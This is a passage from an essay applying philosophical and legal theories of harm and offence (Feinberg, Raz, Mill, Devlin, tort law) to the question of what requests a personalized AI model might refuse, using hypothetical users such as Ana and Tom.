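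Their solution starts from needs, and their main example is a jaguar. A jaguar needs to eat and meets that need by hunting. A broken tooth harms it by making it a worse hunter. Captivity typically harms it too, even if the zoo feeds it well, because it can no longer hunt. Neither harm depends on what the jaguar or anyone else wants.

Human beings also have what McLeod and colleagues call absolute needs, which nobody can give up by choice. A hunger striker refuses food but still needs it. On their account, someone harms a person by causing or prolonging either damage to the person that impairs their powers to meet their needs, or conditions around the person that interfere with those powers. McLeod and colleagues also protect the capacities to judge what is just and to form a view of what makes a life good, which the political philosopher John Rawls thought essential to citizens.

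Mere offence is not harm on this definition. Contaminated water can harm people who never find out about it, but nobody can be offended by something without having an attitude to it. A believer who objects to Ana's cartoon is using a capacity to judge that the cartoon hasn't impaired. The misery of Ana's brother would count as harm only if it made it harder for him to meet his needs. Claiming to be harmed doesn't give anyone a veto, because people can be mistaken about what they need.

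It is less clear whether Tom is harmed under this definition. Earning a living is one way of meeting one's needs, but it is hard to say whether a lukewarm reference interferes with that without first deciding what sort of reference Tom should have had. McLeod and colleagues classify their account as non-comparative, since prolonging damage counts as harm even if it leaves nobody worse off than before. But they allow in a note that the account does involve a comparison with others of the same kind when someone prevents a person from acquiring a capacity at all.

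The biological part of the account largely avoids contested value judgments, since people of any religion or party can agree that poisoned water and broken bones damage capacities everybody needs. The political part does rely on contested judgments, and McLeod and colleagues accept that normative ideas play a greater role when the account moves from what people need as organisms to what they need as free and equal citizens. For example, someone who thinks ordinary people should leave questions of justice to religious authorities has little reason to count Rawls's capacities as needs.

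Even where the definition is factual, choosing it is a value judgment. McLeod and colleagues think any genuine liberalism must exclude offence, and they count it in their account's favour that it does. A believer could accept everything they say about jaguars and poisoned water and still reply that a limit on how people treat each other should protect more than needs. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, argues that the principle is shorthand for a wider normative theory and does not itself explain people's rights and duties. If so, we should expect people with different theories to want different definitions.

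A limit that protected only needs would also allow some things that almost everyone wants to forbid. McLeod and colleagues treat vandalism as wronging the owner without necessarily harming them. They can say this because they reject the part of Mill's principle that makes harm to others the only good moral reason for coercion. The harm limit on personalized AI keeps that part, so an assistant that followed it could help a user plan to spray-paint a rich neighbour's car. To prevent this, a developer would have to add a separate rule about property or define harm to include violating someone's rights.

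## Harm defined as the violation of a right or duty

Many liberals define harm so that an effect on someone is a harm only if it also wrongs them. A vandal who sprays paint on someone's car, for example, wrongs the owner because only the owner gets to decide the car's colour. This is a moralized definition because it uses moral terms such as "wrong", "right" or "duty".

### What people are owed

Feinberg gave the best-known version in *Harm to Others* (1984), where he coined the term "harm principle" (Jacobson 2000). He began with the idea that a harm is a setback to someone's interests. But people consent to some setbacks and suffer others in legitimate competition, so, as Tahzib recounts, Feinberg settled on "a wrongfully set-back interest". A setback is wrongful if it comes from conduct that violates the person's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a professional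 tennis player who loses a competition and a business owner whose rival has a better product. Both losses may be terrible for them, but neither is a harm in Feinberg's sense, because nobody has wronged them.

The other café owner in Ana's town is in the same position as the business owner. If her advertisements are honest, he loses customers he had no right to keep. If her assistant invents a story about rats in his kitchen, he may lose the same customers, but this time she harms him. Ana's letter makes her brother miserable, but it doesn't harm him unless he has a right to her company. The believers are offended, and Feinberg didn't count mere offence as a harm. He dealt with serious offence under a separate rule.

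This definition removes the veto, because an objector now needs a right that the user has violated, and on most theories of rights nobody acquires one by objecting strongly or by finding others who object too. It also excludes the objections that Harsanyi and Dworkin could not, since the owner's wish for customers is sincere and personal but gives him no claim to them. Ana can't settle the matter herself either, since the story about the rats harms the owner even if she thinks he deserved it.

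Raz reached a similar position from a different starting point. He thought harm should not be limited to leaving people worse off than they were before, because "one can harm another by denying him what is due to him". Someone who has a duty to improve your situation and fails to do so harms you, even though you are no worse off than before. On this view, harm is measured against the position a person is entitled to be in.

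That baseline gives better answers in cases that the others handle badly. Folland's robber harms the homeless victim even though an accomplice was waiting, because the victim was entitled to keep those belongings. Similarly, a reference full of lies harms Tom even if Ana would have written it by hand. An assistant therefore has a reason to refuse to write it even when another company's chatbot would.

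The two definitions may not match exactly. In *Harm Principles*, Edwards quotes Raz as writing that one person harms another by making them worse off than they were "or is entitled to be". Read literally, this means Ana harms the café owner, since he had more customers before. But Raz also held that calling an act harmful implies that it is at least presumptively wrong, and Tahzib takes him to mean that an act is harmful only if it breaches a duty. Raz's definition removes the owner's veto only on Tahzib's reading.

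### An empty receptacle

Nobody can apply such a definition without first knowing what people owe one another. Feinberg accepted this, writing that lawmakers need further criteria because without them the harm principle is "a mere empty receptacle". Raz wrote that without a moral theory the principle is "a formal principle lacking specific concrete content and leading to no policy conclusions".

Raz used this definition of harm to defend perfectionism, the view that the state may help people to live good lives, for example by funding the arts or taxing gambling. The usual objection is that a perfectionist state interferes with people whose choices harm no one. Raz replied that people have an interest in living a valuable and autonomous life, and that this interest gives governments a duty to provide enough valuable options. In his view, a government that neglects this duty harms the people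 it should have served, so it respects the harm principle when it acts on the duty.

Tahzib points out that the same argument can be made for other goods. If health and safety replace a valuable autonomous life, the argument implies that the government has a duty to make everyone wear a seatbelt, although Mill ruled out forcing people to do things for their own good.

The template fits Ana's requests just as easily. Someone who believes siblings owe each other lifelong contact will say her letter breaches a duty and so harms her brother. Someone who believes everybody owes respect to what others hold sacred will say the same about the cartoon, and someone who thinks society owes each member a secure livelihood may say it about the advertising plan. All three would be using a moralized definition correctly. They would disagree with Ana about what people owe each other, which is much the same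 disagreement the harm limit was supposed to let everyone avoid.

### Tahzib's grid

Tahzib sorts definitions of harm by whether they depend on other moral and political commitments and by whether they are systematic.

| | Systematic | Unsystematic |
|---|---|---|
| **Moralized** | A full theory of morality or justice determines what counts as harm (Raz) | A collection of separate maxims determines it (Feinberg) |
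| **Not moralized** | A general account determines it, such as a comparison with a baseline (Folland, in some arguments) | Shared intuitions about clear cases determine it (Folland, in others) |

Feinberg belongs on the right of the grid because he deliberately offered no complete moral theory. He thought practical questions could be answered before the ultimate ones, and relied on fifteen "mediating maxims" to decide which setbacks were wrongful. Under these, a setback doesn't count if it is trivial, if the person consented to it, or if the interest set back is wicked. Passing disappointment, anxiety and boredom don't count either. The seriousness of a danger depends on how bad the possible harm is, how likely it is, and how valuable the activity is. A normally harmless act is not a harm just because it hurts someone who is abnormally vulnerable.

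A list like this is practical for a developer because people who would never agree on a theory of justice might agree on most of it. But it is harder to apply to new cases. The maxim about vulnerable people works for an act with an ordinary audience, such as a poster that frightens one passer-by in ten thousand. Ana's assistant, however, writes a different message for each neighbour. If it tailors a message to a neighbour it has identified as easily frightened, it is hard to say what the normal effect of that message would be.

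Tahzib concedes that no argument decisively refutes Feinberg, and that a list of maxims may be the best anyone can do. He prefers a systematic theory partly because it is simpler, and partly because a list doesn't explain why it has these fifteen entries and not others. Relying on intuitions alone is worse. Almost everyone agrees that broken bones and stolen purses are harms, but people disagree about whether it is harmful to be drunk in public, to refuse an easy rescue or to trespass on private land, and without a theory they have no way to argue the point.

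Tahzib also answers Folland's argument that the harm principle doesn't need a theory of harm. Folland relied partly on other principles that leave harm undefined, such as the principle that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Tahzib replies that the harm principle depends mainly on the concept of harm, while the other principle depends mainly on the difference between doing and allowing, which its defenders do explain. Fiona Woollard, for example, spends more than seventy pages on it.

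### Whether harm still explains anything

The systematic, moralized definition that Tahzib favours has the awkward consequence that the word "harm" can become redundant. Suppose a developer explains that the assistant refused to invent the story about the rats because it would harm the café owner. Asked why it would be a harm, the developer answers that people have a right not to have lies told about them. That right already explains the refusal without any mention of harm.

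Tahzib uses freedom of conscience as an example. Many liberals argue that people may believe what they like because beliefs harm nobody else. Under a moralized definition of harm, however, beliefs count as harmless because people have a right to them, so their harmlessness cannot justify the right. The right must rest on something else, such as the value of autonomy. The philosopher David Brink, whom Tahzib quotes, says that harm then becomes "the conclusion of an argument" about whether to interfere. Brink rejects this as a reading of Mill, who offered harm as a reason for interfering.

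The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related worry about Feinberg, which is that if harms matter because they are wrongs, it is unclear why wrongs that harm nobody shouldn't sometimes matter enough to forbid too. Legal moralists conclude that they sometimes do. One of them, Michael Moore, holds that we care about harm to unwilling victims because causing it breaches our moral obligations.

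Tahzib says the harm principle is only nearly redundant, because he thinks it still excludes some theories. He considers a theocrat who borrows Raz's template. The theocrat argues that people have an interest in eternal salvation, so the government has a duty to hold inquisitions against heresy and harms people if it fails in that duty. Inquisitions would then satisfy the harm principle. Tahzib suggests two constraints that would block this argument. One admits only theories that are at least minimally plausible, and the other only those faithful to the motives behind the harm principle.

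Either constraint would rule out the inquisition, but the theocrat would accept neither, because theocrats think salvation is the weightiest interest anyone has and don't share liberals' motives. Tahzib could still be right, but part of the appeal of the harm limit was that people who disagree about religion could all accept it, and a theocrat can't accept this version.

Most real disputes are also much milder than this one. Tahzib describes the constraint as very weak, and Kantian, utilitarian, libertarian and perfectionist theories all pass it. Their adherents can still disagree about Ana's campaign messages. A libertarian might see them only as speech that the neighbours are free to ignore. A follower of Raz might think that messages tailored to each neighbour's weak points make it harder for them to choose for themselves, and so breach a duty to protect their autonomy.

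Tahzib concludes that philosophers should probably stop arguing about harm and compare theories of justice directly. He quotes Bradley's advice to let harm "go the way of phlogiston", a substance that chemists once believed was released by burning things.

The legal scholar Smith (2004) is more hostile in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, calling the principle an "empty vessel" into which advocates pour whatever values they already favour. Smith argues that this damages public debate because advocates can promote their values by praising the principle, without ever having to defend them. Smith accuses Mill and Feinberg of doing this and would like to see the principle "retired from duty".

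This seems too harsh on Feinberg, who said that the principle needed moral content and wrote a long book supplying it. His version also has consequences that many people would dislike. It gives the state no ground for stopping a bloody gladiatorial contest between volunteers in front of a willing audience, because no one there is wronged. An opponent could claim that everyone has a right to live in a society without such shows, which would make the contest harmful on his definition, but they would have to state and defend that right.

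Smith's charge applies much better to a rule that leaves harm undefined. A company that promises to stop only "harm to others" sounds neutral, even if its staff decide privately which of the café owner's or the believer's complaints are legitimate. If the company published the list of rights behind its rule, it would answer most of the charge, and people could then argue about the rights.

### Keeping harm and wrong apart

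Edwards thinks much of this criticism is aimed at a single "harm principle" that doesn't exist. Writers have defended many different principles under that name, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to the others. Mill held that preventing harm is the only purpose that can justify coercion, while Feinberg considered it one good reason among others. Under some of the principles, the test of a law is whether the conduct it forbids is harmful. Under others, it is whether forbidding the conduct would probably prevent harm, or whether the lawmaker is trying to prevent harm. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* describes a similar ambiguity in Mill. If people may interfere only with conduct that causes harm, they can't compel anyone to help a stranger, but they can if preventing harm is enough to justify interfering.

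The difference matters in a case that the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein made famous. Someone enters your home without permission, takes a nap in your bed and leaves, and you never find out. Most liberals think the state may forbid this, but it is hard to find any harm in it. The legal philosopher Antony Duff argued that defenders of the harm principle must then either admit an exception or stretch the definition of harm to cover the nap, and that the principle becomes vacuous if they stretch the definition whenever they want to forbid something.

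Edwards avoids the choice by asking whether a ban would prevent harm. If the law forbade only harmful trespass, rather than all trespass, more people would let themselves into houses they believed were empty, and some would be mistaken. Other people would spend money on locks or feel less at ease at home. So the ban can be justified without changing the definition of harm, even though the nap itself harms nobody. Duff objects that this is the wrong reason for the ban, since the intruder wrongs the person whose bed it is, whatever other intruders might do. Edwards argues that his principle survives this objection too.

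He also rejects Feinberg's motive for moralizing harm. If only wrongful acts should be crimes, lawmakers can adopt a second principle that says so, without "a special conception of harm". A harm limit could likewise block an output only if it both harms and wrongs a third party. Ana's honest advertisements would harm the café owner in the ordinary sense, by worsening his prospects, but her assistant would still write them because they don't wrong him. This is more candid than telling a bankrupt man that he has suffered no harm. It also separates the part of the decision that evidence can settle from the moral judgment about which acts are wrong, which the developer still has to make.

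A developer also writes rules for kinds of requests across millions of users, so it is natural to ask what refusing would prevent. But refusing prevents little when users can easily manage without the assistant, as with Tom's dishonest reference.

Edwards also shows that the content of a harm principle depends on the argument for having one. One argument is that criminal law harms prisoners, their families and people convicted by mistake in ways that lawmakers can't control, so perhaps only preventing other harm can justify using it. Another is that a state may impose duties on people only if breaking them would give somebody else a grievance. Neither argument applies easily to a chatbot, since a refusal sends nobody to prison and an AI company is not a state. Developers who want to restrict users only to prevent harm therefore need a different reason. Altman's was that it should be "your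 AI", which explains why users should have wide freedom but not what they owe to everyone else.

### Consent and independence

Some philosophers pair harm with a less contested moral term, such as consent. Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, proposes that society may interfere only to prevent non-consensual harm, whoever suffers it. This explains why two boxers may hit each other. It also helps with two of Mill's puzzling examples, in which the person at risk is the one who acts. Mill would let us briefly stop someone from crossing an unsafe bridge in order to warn them, and would not enforce a contract in which someone sells themselves into slavery.

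Whether someone agreed to something is often a matter of fact. But third parties, by definition, did not ask for the output that affects them, and few have consented to it in any other way. The café owner never agreed to lose customers. If every unwelcome effect without consent counted as harm, anyone affected could again veto an output by withholding consent. Saunders avoids this by counting only effects on people's interests, and he accepts that the principle is incomplete without an account of what those interests are. He cites Jeremy Waldron's view that, for Mill, nobody has an interest in avoiding the distress of having their convictions challenged. A believer who counts peace of mind about God among people's most important interests will want a different account.

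Saunders mentions Onora O'Neill's argument that a person can consent to one thing without consenting to what it involves. Ana's neighbours may have joined a mailing list for news about the street, but that doesn't obviously mean they agreed to have an AI work out which argument would persuade each of them.

Ripstein, who devised the nap example, wants to drop harm altogether. In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), he argues that anyone who takes seriously Mill's own remark that over body and mind "the individual is sovereign" should give up the harm principle. His replacement, the sovereignty principle, protects each person's independence from other people's choices. Roughly, nobody may use or damage what is yours, including your body, without your permission. The napper and the vandal both do this, whether or not you end up worse off. Ana's advertisements do not violate the principle, because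 customers don't belong to a café.

The sovereignty principle gives clear answers where people agree about what belongs to whom. Where they disagree, it needs a theory of property and personal rights, just as Feinberg's definition does. In *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, the legal philosopher Tadros (2011) adds that the principle protects people from harm only when someone has interfered with their sovereignty, which is especially unattractive for people who lack the capacity to govern themselves. An infant can suffer harm long before it can make choices for others to respect. Tadros concludes that a sound principle would have to draw on both harm and sovereignty. A later chapter, *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023), likewise gives priority to neither harm nor sovereignty.

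### Argument or collective choice

All these proposals depend on values at some point, but it doesn't follow that people must settle those values by voting. Devlin came close to thinking they must. He argued that a lawmaker should look for "not the true belief but the common belief", because otherwise an educated elite would decide moral questions. Hart distinguished the morality that a society happens to accept from the critical standards by which anyone can judge it. Feinberg likewise held that a reason for punishing people must be morally correct, however popular it is.

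Devlin didn't follow his rule consistently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, he treated privacy and liberty as limits on the law and never suggested that they would lapse if ordinary people stopped caring about them. If most people wanted adultery to be a crime whatever the effect on privacy, his method would seem to require him to drop that protection. Anyone who uses a moralized definition of harm faces the same choice. If rights depend on common belief, a majority can change what counts as harm to a minority by changing its mind. If they depend on what is true or best justified, they should be identified by argument, since a poll shows only what people currently think.

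Feinberg's maxims and Raz's theory both rely on moral argument, which seldom ends in agreement, and being right doesn't by itself give a person the authority to decide for everyone else. Devlin's fear of an elite is partly justified here. The staff of an AI company might reason carefully about the cartoon and reach the correct answer, but the believers could still ask what gave the staff the authority to decide.

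## Offence and emotional hurt

Ana's cartoon and letter affect other people mainly through their feelings. They cause no financial loss or physical injury, but the believers and her brother may suffer more than someone who loses a purse. Legal philosophers use "offence" broadly to mean any unwelcome state of mind caused by someone else's conduct, such as disgust, embarrassment, irritation or affront. Moral distress is upset caused by simply knowing that something happens, even out of sight. Emotional injury is lasting damage to a person's mental life, such as a depression that follows months of abuse.

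A believer who sees a cartoon online and feels insulted is offended, while one who never looks at it but can't bear that it exists is morally distressed. Someone made miserable by a letter is hurt, and if the misery lasts for years it may become an emotional injury.

### Mill's comparison with a thief

In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill observed that many people regard any conduct they find distasteful as an injury to themselves. He described a religious bigot who, when accused of disregarding others' religious feelings, replies that they disregard his by persisting in their abominable worship. Mill answered that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for their own opinion and the feeling of someone offended that they hold it, just as there is none between a thief's desire to take a purse and the owner's desire to keep it.

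Mill's comparison of the offended person to a thief works because the purse belongs to its owner. The thief may want the money more than the owner does, but that gives the thief no claim to it. Mill thought people's opinions and tastes were their own in the same way, so he had no need to measure how offended anybody was. A liberal will readily accept that opinions and tastes belong to the people who hold them. A bigot who thinks everyone owes God the right kind of worship denies that worship is a private possession, so the comparison gives him no reason to change his mind.

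It also covers less than Ana needs, because it protects holding an opinion and she wants to publish a cartoon. Mill defended free expression separately, in his second chapter. He thought the law should not punish sarcasm and invective, although public opinion might condemn them. He worried most about abuse directed at unpopular views, because it frightens people out of voicing them. On that reasoning, Ana deserves more criticism if the believers are a small minority in her town than if they run it. Mill also accepted that the law may forbid some acts in public that are nobody else's business in private. He gave offences against decency as an example but declined to discuss them.

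### Feinberg's bus ride

Feinberg discussed offence at book length in *Offense to Others* (1985). He didn't think people have an interest as such in not being offended, so he gave offence a separate principle. His offense principle holds that there is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition if it would probably be an effective and necessary way to prevent serious offence to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hart was willing to accept offence as a ground for coercion in some cases, while Mill and Raz rejected it.

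Feinberg used 31 short stories about a ride on a crowded bus to persuade readers that they already accepted the principle. The lecture slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Liberalism, Toleration, and Freedom of Speech* (2023) reproduce them. One passenger scrapes his fingernails across a slate. Mourners break open a coffin and hammer the face of the corpse. A young man wears a T-shirt showing Christ on the cross above the words "Hang in there, baby!" In another story you are a devout Catholic, and a man coming from a rally carries an abusive caricature of the Pope. Other passengers have sex, eat vomit or won't stop talking. None of these passengers harms you in Feinberg's sense, but he expected most readers to want the law to stop at least some of them.

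His explanation was that offence resembles a nuisance, such as a loud noise or a foul smell. It takes over your attention, so you have to stop what you were doing and cope with it. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, points out that this makes the case for regulation a liberal one, because being offended can limit a person's freedom. Simpson calls liberals who accept the argument "Balancers". "Hard-nosed" liberals reply that offence is a natural result of living among people who differ, and that the law should not protect anyone from it.

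Feinberg weighed the seriousness of an offence against the reasonableness of the conduct, rather than seeking to ban whatever offends. *Offense to Others*, Brubaker's 1986 review of Feinberg's book of the same title, sets out the factors he used in detail. Most of them combine a question of fact with a question of value, as Ana's cartoon shows.

| Factor | What evidence could show | What somebody has to judge |
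|---|---|---|
| Intensity, duration and extent | How upset people are, for how long, and how many of them | How much upset is enough |
| Avoidability | How easily they can scroll past the cartoon or block it | How much trouble they should have to take |
| Consent | Whether they chose to look | Whether following the café's page counts as choosing |
| Unusual sensitivity | How most people react | Whether to compare a believer with the whole town or with other believers |
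| Value of the conduct | What Ana and her readers get from it | How much mocking a religion is worth |
| Alternatives | Whether she could show it only to friends | Whether that is a fair substitute |
| Motive | Whether she is acting out of spite | How heavily spite should count |

The judgment about sensitivity is easy to overlook because "most people" sounds like a statistic. The dissertation *Offensive Conduct* criticises the law's "standard person" for neglecting groups with unusual vulnerabilities, some of which society created. If the whole town is the standard, every member of a small faith may count as oversensitive. Even after settling every row of the table, someone still has to weigh the believers' upset against the value of satire, and the two have no common unit.

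Feinberg's own weighting would probably protect the cartoon online, because he gave the expression of opinion special weight and people can leave a web page more easily than a moving bus. If Ana hung a large print of it opposite a place of worship, the balance might go against her, since believers couldn't avoid it and she would have other places to show it. A believer's personalized assistant could also hide such cartoons, which would help people who dislike seeing them but not those who dislike their existence.

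A more basic criticism is that Feinberg deliberately ignored people's reasons for taking offence. He thought a ban seemed reasonable if nearly everyone took intense offence and the conduct had hardly any value, even when the offence was unreasonable. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, reply that this risks "aesthetic majoritarianism". For example, the case for banning begging would grow stronger as the public became more irritated by beggars. If the beggars had no other way to live, that would count against a ban, but enough irritation could in principle outweigh it.

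On one view, the conduct must also wrong the people it offends. Someone who hates luminous orange ties can't complain merely because a stranger wears one. They may have a complaint if the wearer chose the tie to insult them at an Irish society's St Patrick's Day ball because, on this view, human dignity gives people a claim against intentionally demeaning treatment. A similar argument applies to a couple having sex on a bus, since people have an interest in not being drawn into strangers' intimate lives.

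In the cartoon case, the requirement shifts attention from how many people are offended to whether Ana demeans the believers or only ridicules their doctrine. A group therefore can't win just by being large or angry. But many believers would reject the distinction because they think an insult to their god is an insult to them. Much like Feinberg's definition of harm, the requirement replaces a rule that follows public feeling with a moral judgment that people will disagree about.

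Simpson's practical objection applies even if Feinberg is right about freedom. He distinguishes raw offence, the immediate aversion to a nasty sight, from processed offence, which lasts longer and depends on what people think the event meant. An accidental glimpse of a stranger's genitals at a sports match may be unpleasant, but the same sight is much more disturbing when a flasher intends it. Simpson argues that laws against offence may teach people to take offence more often, and so increase the loss of freedom the laws were supposed to prevent. This is a plausible conjecture. If assistants refused to write whatever a group found offensive, its members might learn to feel sincerely offended more often.

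### Distress at what other people do unseen

Moral distress, which Feinberg called "profound offense", is harder for him to handle because people can feel it without witnessing the conduct. They are upset because they think the conduct is wrong, whereas they think an ordinary nuisance is wrong because it upsets them. One of his examples is a principled vegetarian for whom the mere presence of a meat eater in the community may be as painful as a blow to the face.

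Feinberg thought that people who want to ban unwitnessed offensive conduct misdescribe their complaint if they appeal to their own distress, since what troubles them is the act. If they appeal instead to the wrongness of the act, they rely on legal moralism, which a liberal rejects. He expected the distress to subside once people saw that the act violated nobody's rights. He made an exception for offence that is also personal, as when a widow learns that scientists smashed her dead husband's face in an experiment.

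Brubaker praises the book but thinks this argument will convince only people who are already liberals. If someone horrified by the desecration of a religious icon is told that liberals by definition can't act on that horror, they may conclude that liberalism is mistaken. Brubaker seems right about Feinberg's argument, though his objection doesn't settle whether the horrified person has a better one.

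In his 1959 lecture *The Enforcement of Morals*, Devlin replied to a British government committee that had recommended in 1957 legalising private homosexual acts between men, on the ground that private morality is not the law's business. He argued that a society consists partly of its shared morality, which it may defend as it defends its government. In his view, toleration ends when ordinary people's feelings reach a certain pitch of "intolerance, indignation and disgust", as The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis* recounts. A majority's dislike was not enough. The feeling had to be genuine, and he looked for it in the sort of person who sits on a jury.

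Hart answered that every society needs some shared morality, but a society isn't identical with the morality it has at a given moment. If it were, every change in moral opinion would destroy one society and create another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Devlin gave no evidence that any society had collapsed because it stopped enforcing its moral rules, and that some societies, such as South Africa under apartheid, are better replaced. Hart also objected that even strong disgust may rest on prejudice, superstition or misunderstanding. He added that if people had a right to be protected from the distress of merely knowing what others do, the only liberty left would be to do "those things to which no one seriously objects".

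Devlin applied his test more mildly than its reputation suggests. He thought public disgust at cruelty to animals was strong enough to justify a ban, but that disgust at private homosexual acts was not. He reached the second conclusion by estimating how strongly people felt, so a more hostile public would have changed it. He also saw that indignation comes in waves, and warned that a law will lose respect if it looks arbitrary after the wave has passed. In Ana's case, the result would vary from town to town. An assistant following Devlin's test would refuse to draw the cartoon where most people found mockery of God unbearable. Hart's arguments persuaded most philosophers, although Lacey (2023), in *Patrick Devlin, The Enforcement of Morals (1965)*, describes a recent revival of the wider legal moralist tradition.

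A different response is to deny that moral distress is bad. Waldron (1987), in *Mill and the value of moral distress*, argues that Mill must have regarded it as a positive good. Mill valued moral confrontation because it shakes people out of complacency and so helps society improve. If people in a town were never disturbed by how their neighbours live or think, that would suggest they had stopped confronting one another's ideas. Waldron adds that this view conflicts with Mill's utilitarianism only if utilitarianism means just adding up pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

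Waldron also argues that whether moral distress is harm depends on Mill's reasons for having the harm principle, and can't be settled by analysing the concept of harm. This is good support for the claim that a harm limit expresses values, because a definition that excludes moral distress does so for the sake of something, in this case moral progress through argument. Someone who already knows the truth by revelation has little use for that kind of progress. Waldron's argument also suits some outputs better than others. A cartoon that makes a believer think about their faith may do what Mill hoped, whereas ten thousand generated variations posted in a week might only lead believers to stay offline.

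### A test that appeals to the community

American law lets people sue for money over serious emotional hurt, under a rule that refers openly to what the community thinks. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law of civil wrongs (torts) by a private body of lawyers, says that people are liable if they intentionally or recklessly cause severe emotional distress by "extreme and outrageous conduct". Its commentary says that in the typical case, an average member of the community who heard the facts would resent the person responsible and exclaim "Outrageous!" Insults, threats and petty oppressions are not enough, and people must put up with acts that are "definitely inconsiderate and unkind". The New Jersey Courts give jurors much the same instructions.

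Whether distress is severe is largely a medical question. In *Kazatsky v. King David Memorial Park* (1987), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania considered a claim by the parents of premature twins who had died within days of birth. The cemetery where the parents had bought two burial plots later billed them $143 for care and turf, and would not look after the graves until they paid. When they held a small ceremony for the gravestone in pouring rain, one of the owners drove up, offered condolences and reminded them of the bill. The parents lost because they produced no expert evidence of their injuries, and the court did not decide whether the cemetery's conduct was outrageous.

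The court did explain why that question would have been difficult. It quoted the legal scholar Daniel Givelber, who wrote that the word "outrageous" is "neither value-free nor exacting". Everyone can agree that a battery requires physical contact, but "outrageous" evaluates conduct without describing it. Givelber also doubted that the community always has a shared view. Businesses and consumers probably disagree about how to collect debts, and employers and employees about when it is fair to dismiss someone. In *Rockhill v. Pollard*, the Oregon Supreme Court found the Restatement's summary "of minimal aid" in marking the limits.

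Some of the difficulty comes from the word "outrageous" itself. In his lecture *The Idea of the Obscene*, Feinberg (1980) analysed similar words, such as "disgusting" and "frightening". Someone who calls a thing disgusting usually predicts that it would disgust the average person, implies that it disgusts them too, and endorses disgust as the right reaction. But a speaker can mean only some of these. A nutritionist may say that eating insects is disgusting, meaning that it disgusts most people, while insisting that grasshoppers are good food and nobody should mind eating them.

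If "outrageous" works the same way, the tort could depend on either a prediction or an endorsement. A survey could check the prediction. But suppose most people in a town despise former prisoners and would not resent a landlord who tormented one. The landlord's conduct would not count as outrageous based on the survey, and a judge who still called it outrageous would be making a moral judgment of their own.

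Courts don't conduct such surveys; as Givelber put it, "courts are not polling agencies". A judge decides whether reasonable jurors could find the conduct outrageous, and if so a jury hears both sides and discusses the case before reaching a verdict. Jurors do combine their judgments into one verdict, but they judge a single set of facts on the evidence. So even this test, which explicitly refers to the average member of the community, doesn't require adding up the preferences of the whole community.

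### Jerry Falwell and Hustler

The U.S. Supreme Court restricted the tort in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* had printed a mock advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known Protestant minister, described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse while drunk. Small print labelled it a parody. A jury found that no one could reasonably take it as fact, so it rejected Falwell's libel claim, but it awarded him damages for emotional distress.

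The court reversed the award without dissent. It doubted that any principled standard could separate the parody from the harsh political cartoons that Americans had long valued, and it was sure that "outrageous" was not such a standard. The word has "an inherent subjectiveness", and using it as the test would let jurors punish speakers for views they disliked. Public figures therefore can't recover damages for distress at such a publication unless it contains a false statement of fact, made by someone who knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

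This rule replaces a question about values with a question about facts, since a court can investigate whether a statement is false and what its author knew. The rule still isn't neutral, because the court gave free public debate more weight than the feelings of public figures. A country that cared more about respect could reasonably choose differently. The justices reached the rule by interpreting a constitution, not by a vote of citizens, and they thought most people would probably find the parody repugnant.

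The ruling also left the tort in place for private people, and the court thought it quite understandable that states impose liability for outrageous conduct. The decision does not directly cover Ana's cartoon, because it mocks a religion rather than a particular person. But the reasoning protects it well, since a claim could rest only on the fact that her views upset people. If she added a named neighbour who is not a public figure, the cartoon would come closer to the conduct that the tort covers.

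### Where the letter and the cartoon part

Ana's letter to her brother raises a different problem, because it is addressed to him and he can't avoid it. Mill thought we have a right to avoid people whose company we dislike, "though not to parade the avoidance". That would cover a private letter but not a post telling the whole town why she has cut him off. Mill also thought that people who cause their families grief may deserve reproach for unkindness, unless they have a more pressing duty or are reasonably putting themselves first. An assistant could follow both opinions by writing the letter and telling Ana that it seems harsh, but not if its only options are to comply or refuse.

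Feinberg's factors give the same result in more steps. Ana's brother's distress is intense, lasting and hard to avoid, but choosing whom to have in her life matters a great deal to her, and she can't end contact without letting him know somehow. Simester and von Hirsch would ask whether the letter is meant to demean him. Devlin's ordinary person would probably feel no disgust at an estrangement between adults, except where family duty is close to sacred. Under the tort, a letter like this is at worst inconsiderate and unkind.

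The answer could change if Ana's brother were fragile. The Restatement's commentary allows conduct to count as outrageous because the person responsible knew that the victim was unusually susceptible to distress. Feinberg gave less weight to unusual sensitivity. Both positions are sensible in their own settings, since a stranger on a bus can't know who is fragile but a sister often does. An assistant that had helped Ana for years might also know, from what she had told it. If she mentioned that her brother had once attempted suicide and asked for the wording that would hurt him most, the Restatement's approach would give the assistant a reason to refuse, though it would still write a plain version of the letter.

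All these tests would normally allow Ana to send the letter, but they give different answers about the cartoon. Mill and the Supreme Court would protect it, Feinberg's answer depends on where she shows it, and Devlin's depends on how strongly the public feels. The letter would often cause more suffering, because years of misery are worse than an unpleasant afternoon. It is still the easier case because the people who devised the tests mostly agree that adults may choose their own company. A reader who thinks that brothers and sisters belong to each other for life would find the letter harder to defend than the cartoon.

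## Losses in business competition and in politics

The other café owner's loss is easier to prove than a believer's distress. If Ana's advertising plan works, his accounts will show the loss. The neighbours who want to keep driving down their own street would also lose something concrete if her campaign succeeded. Yet most people would call neither loss a harm, however large, as long as Ana won fairly.

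Mill wrote in the last chapter of *On Liberty* that whoever gets a place in an overcrowded profession, or does best in a competitive examination, gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. He thought it better for mankind in general that people should pursue their aims anyway, so society gives "disappointed competitors" no legal or moral right to be spared this suffering. It interferes only when someone wins by means that it is against the general interest to permit, namely "fraud or treachery, and force".

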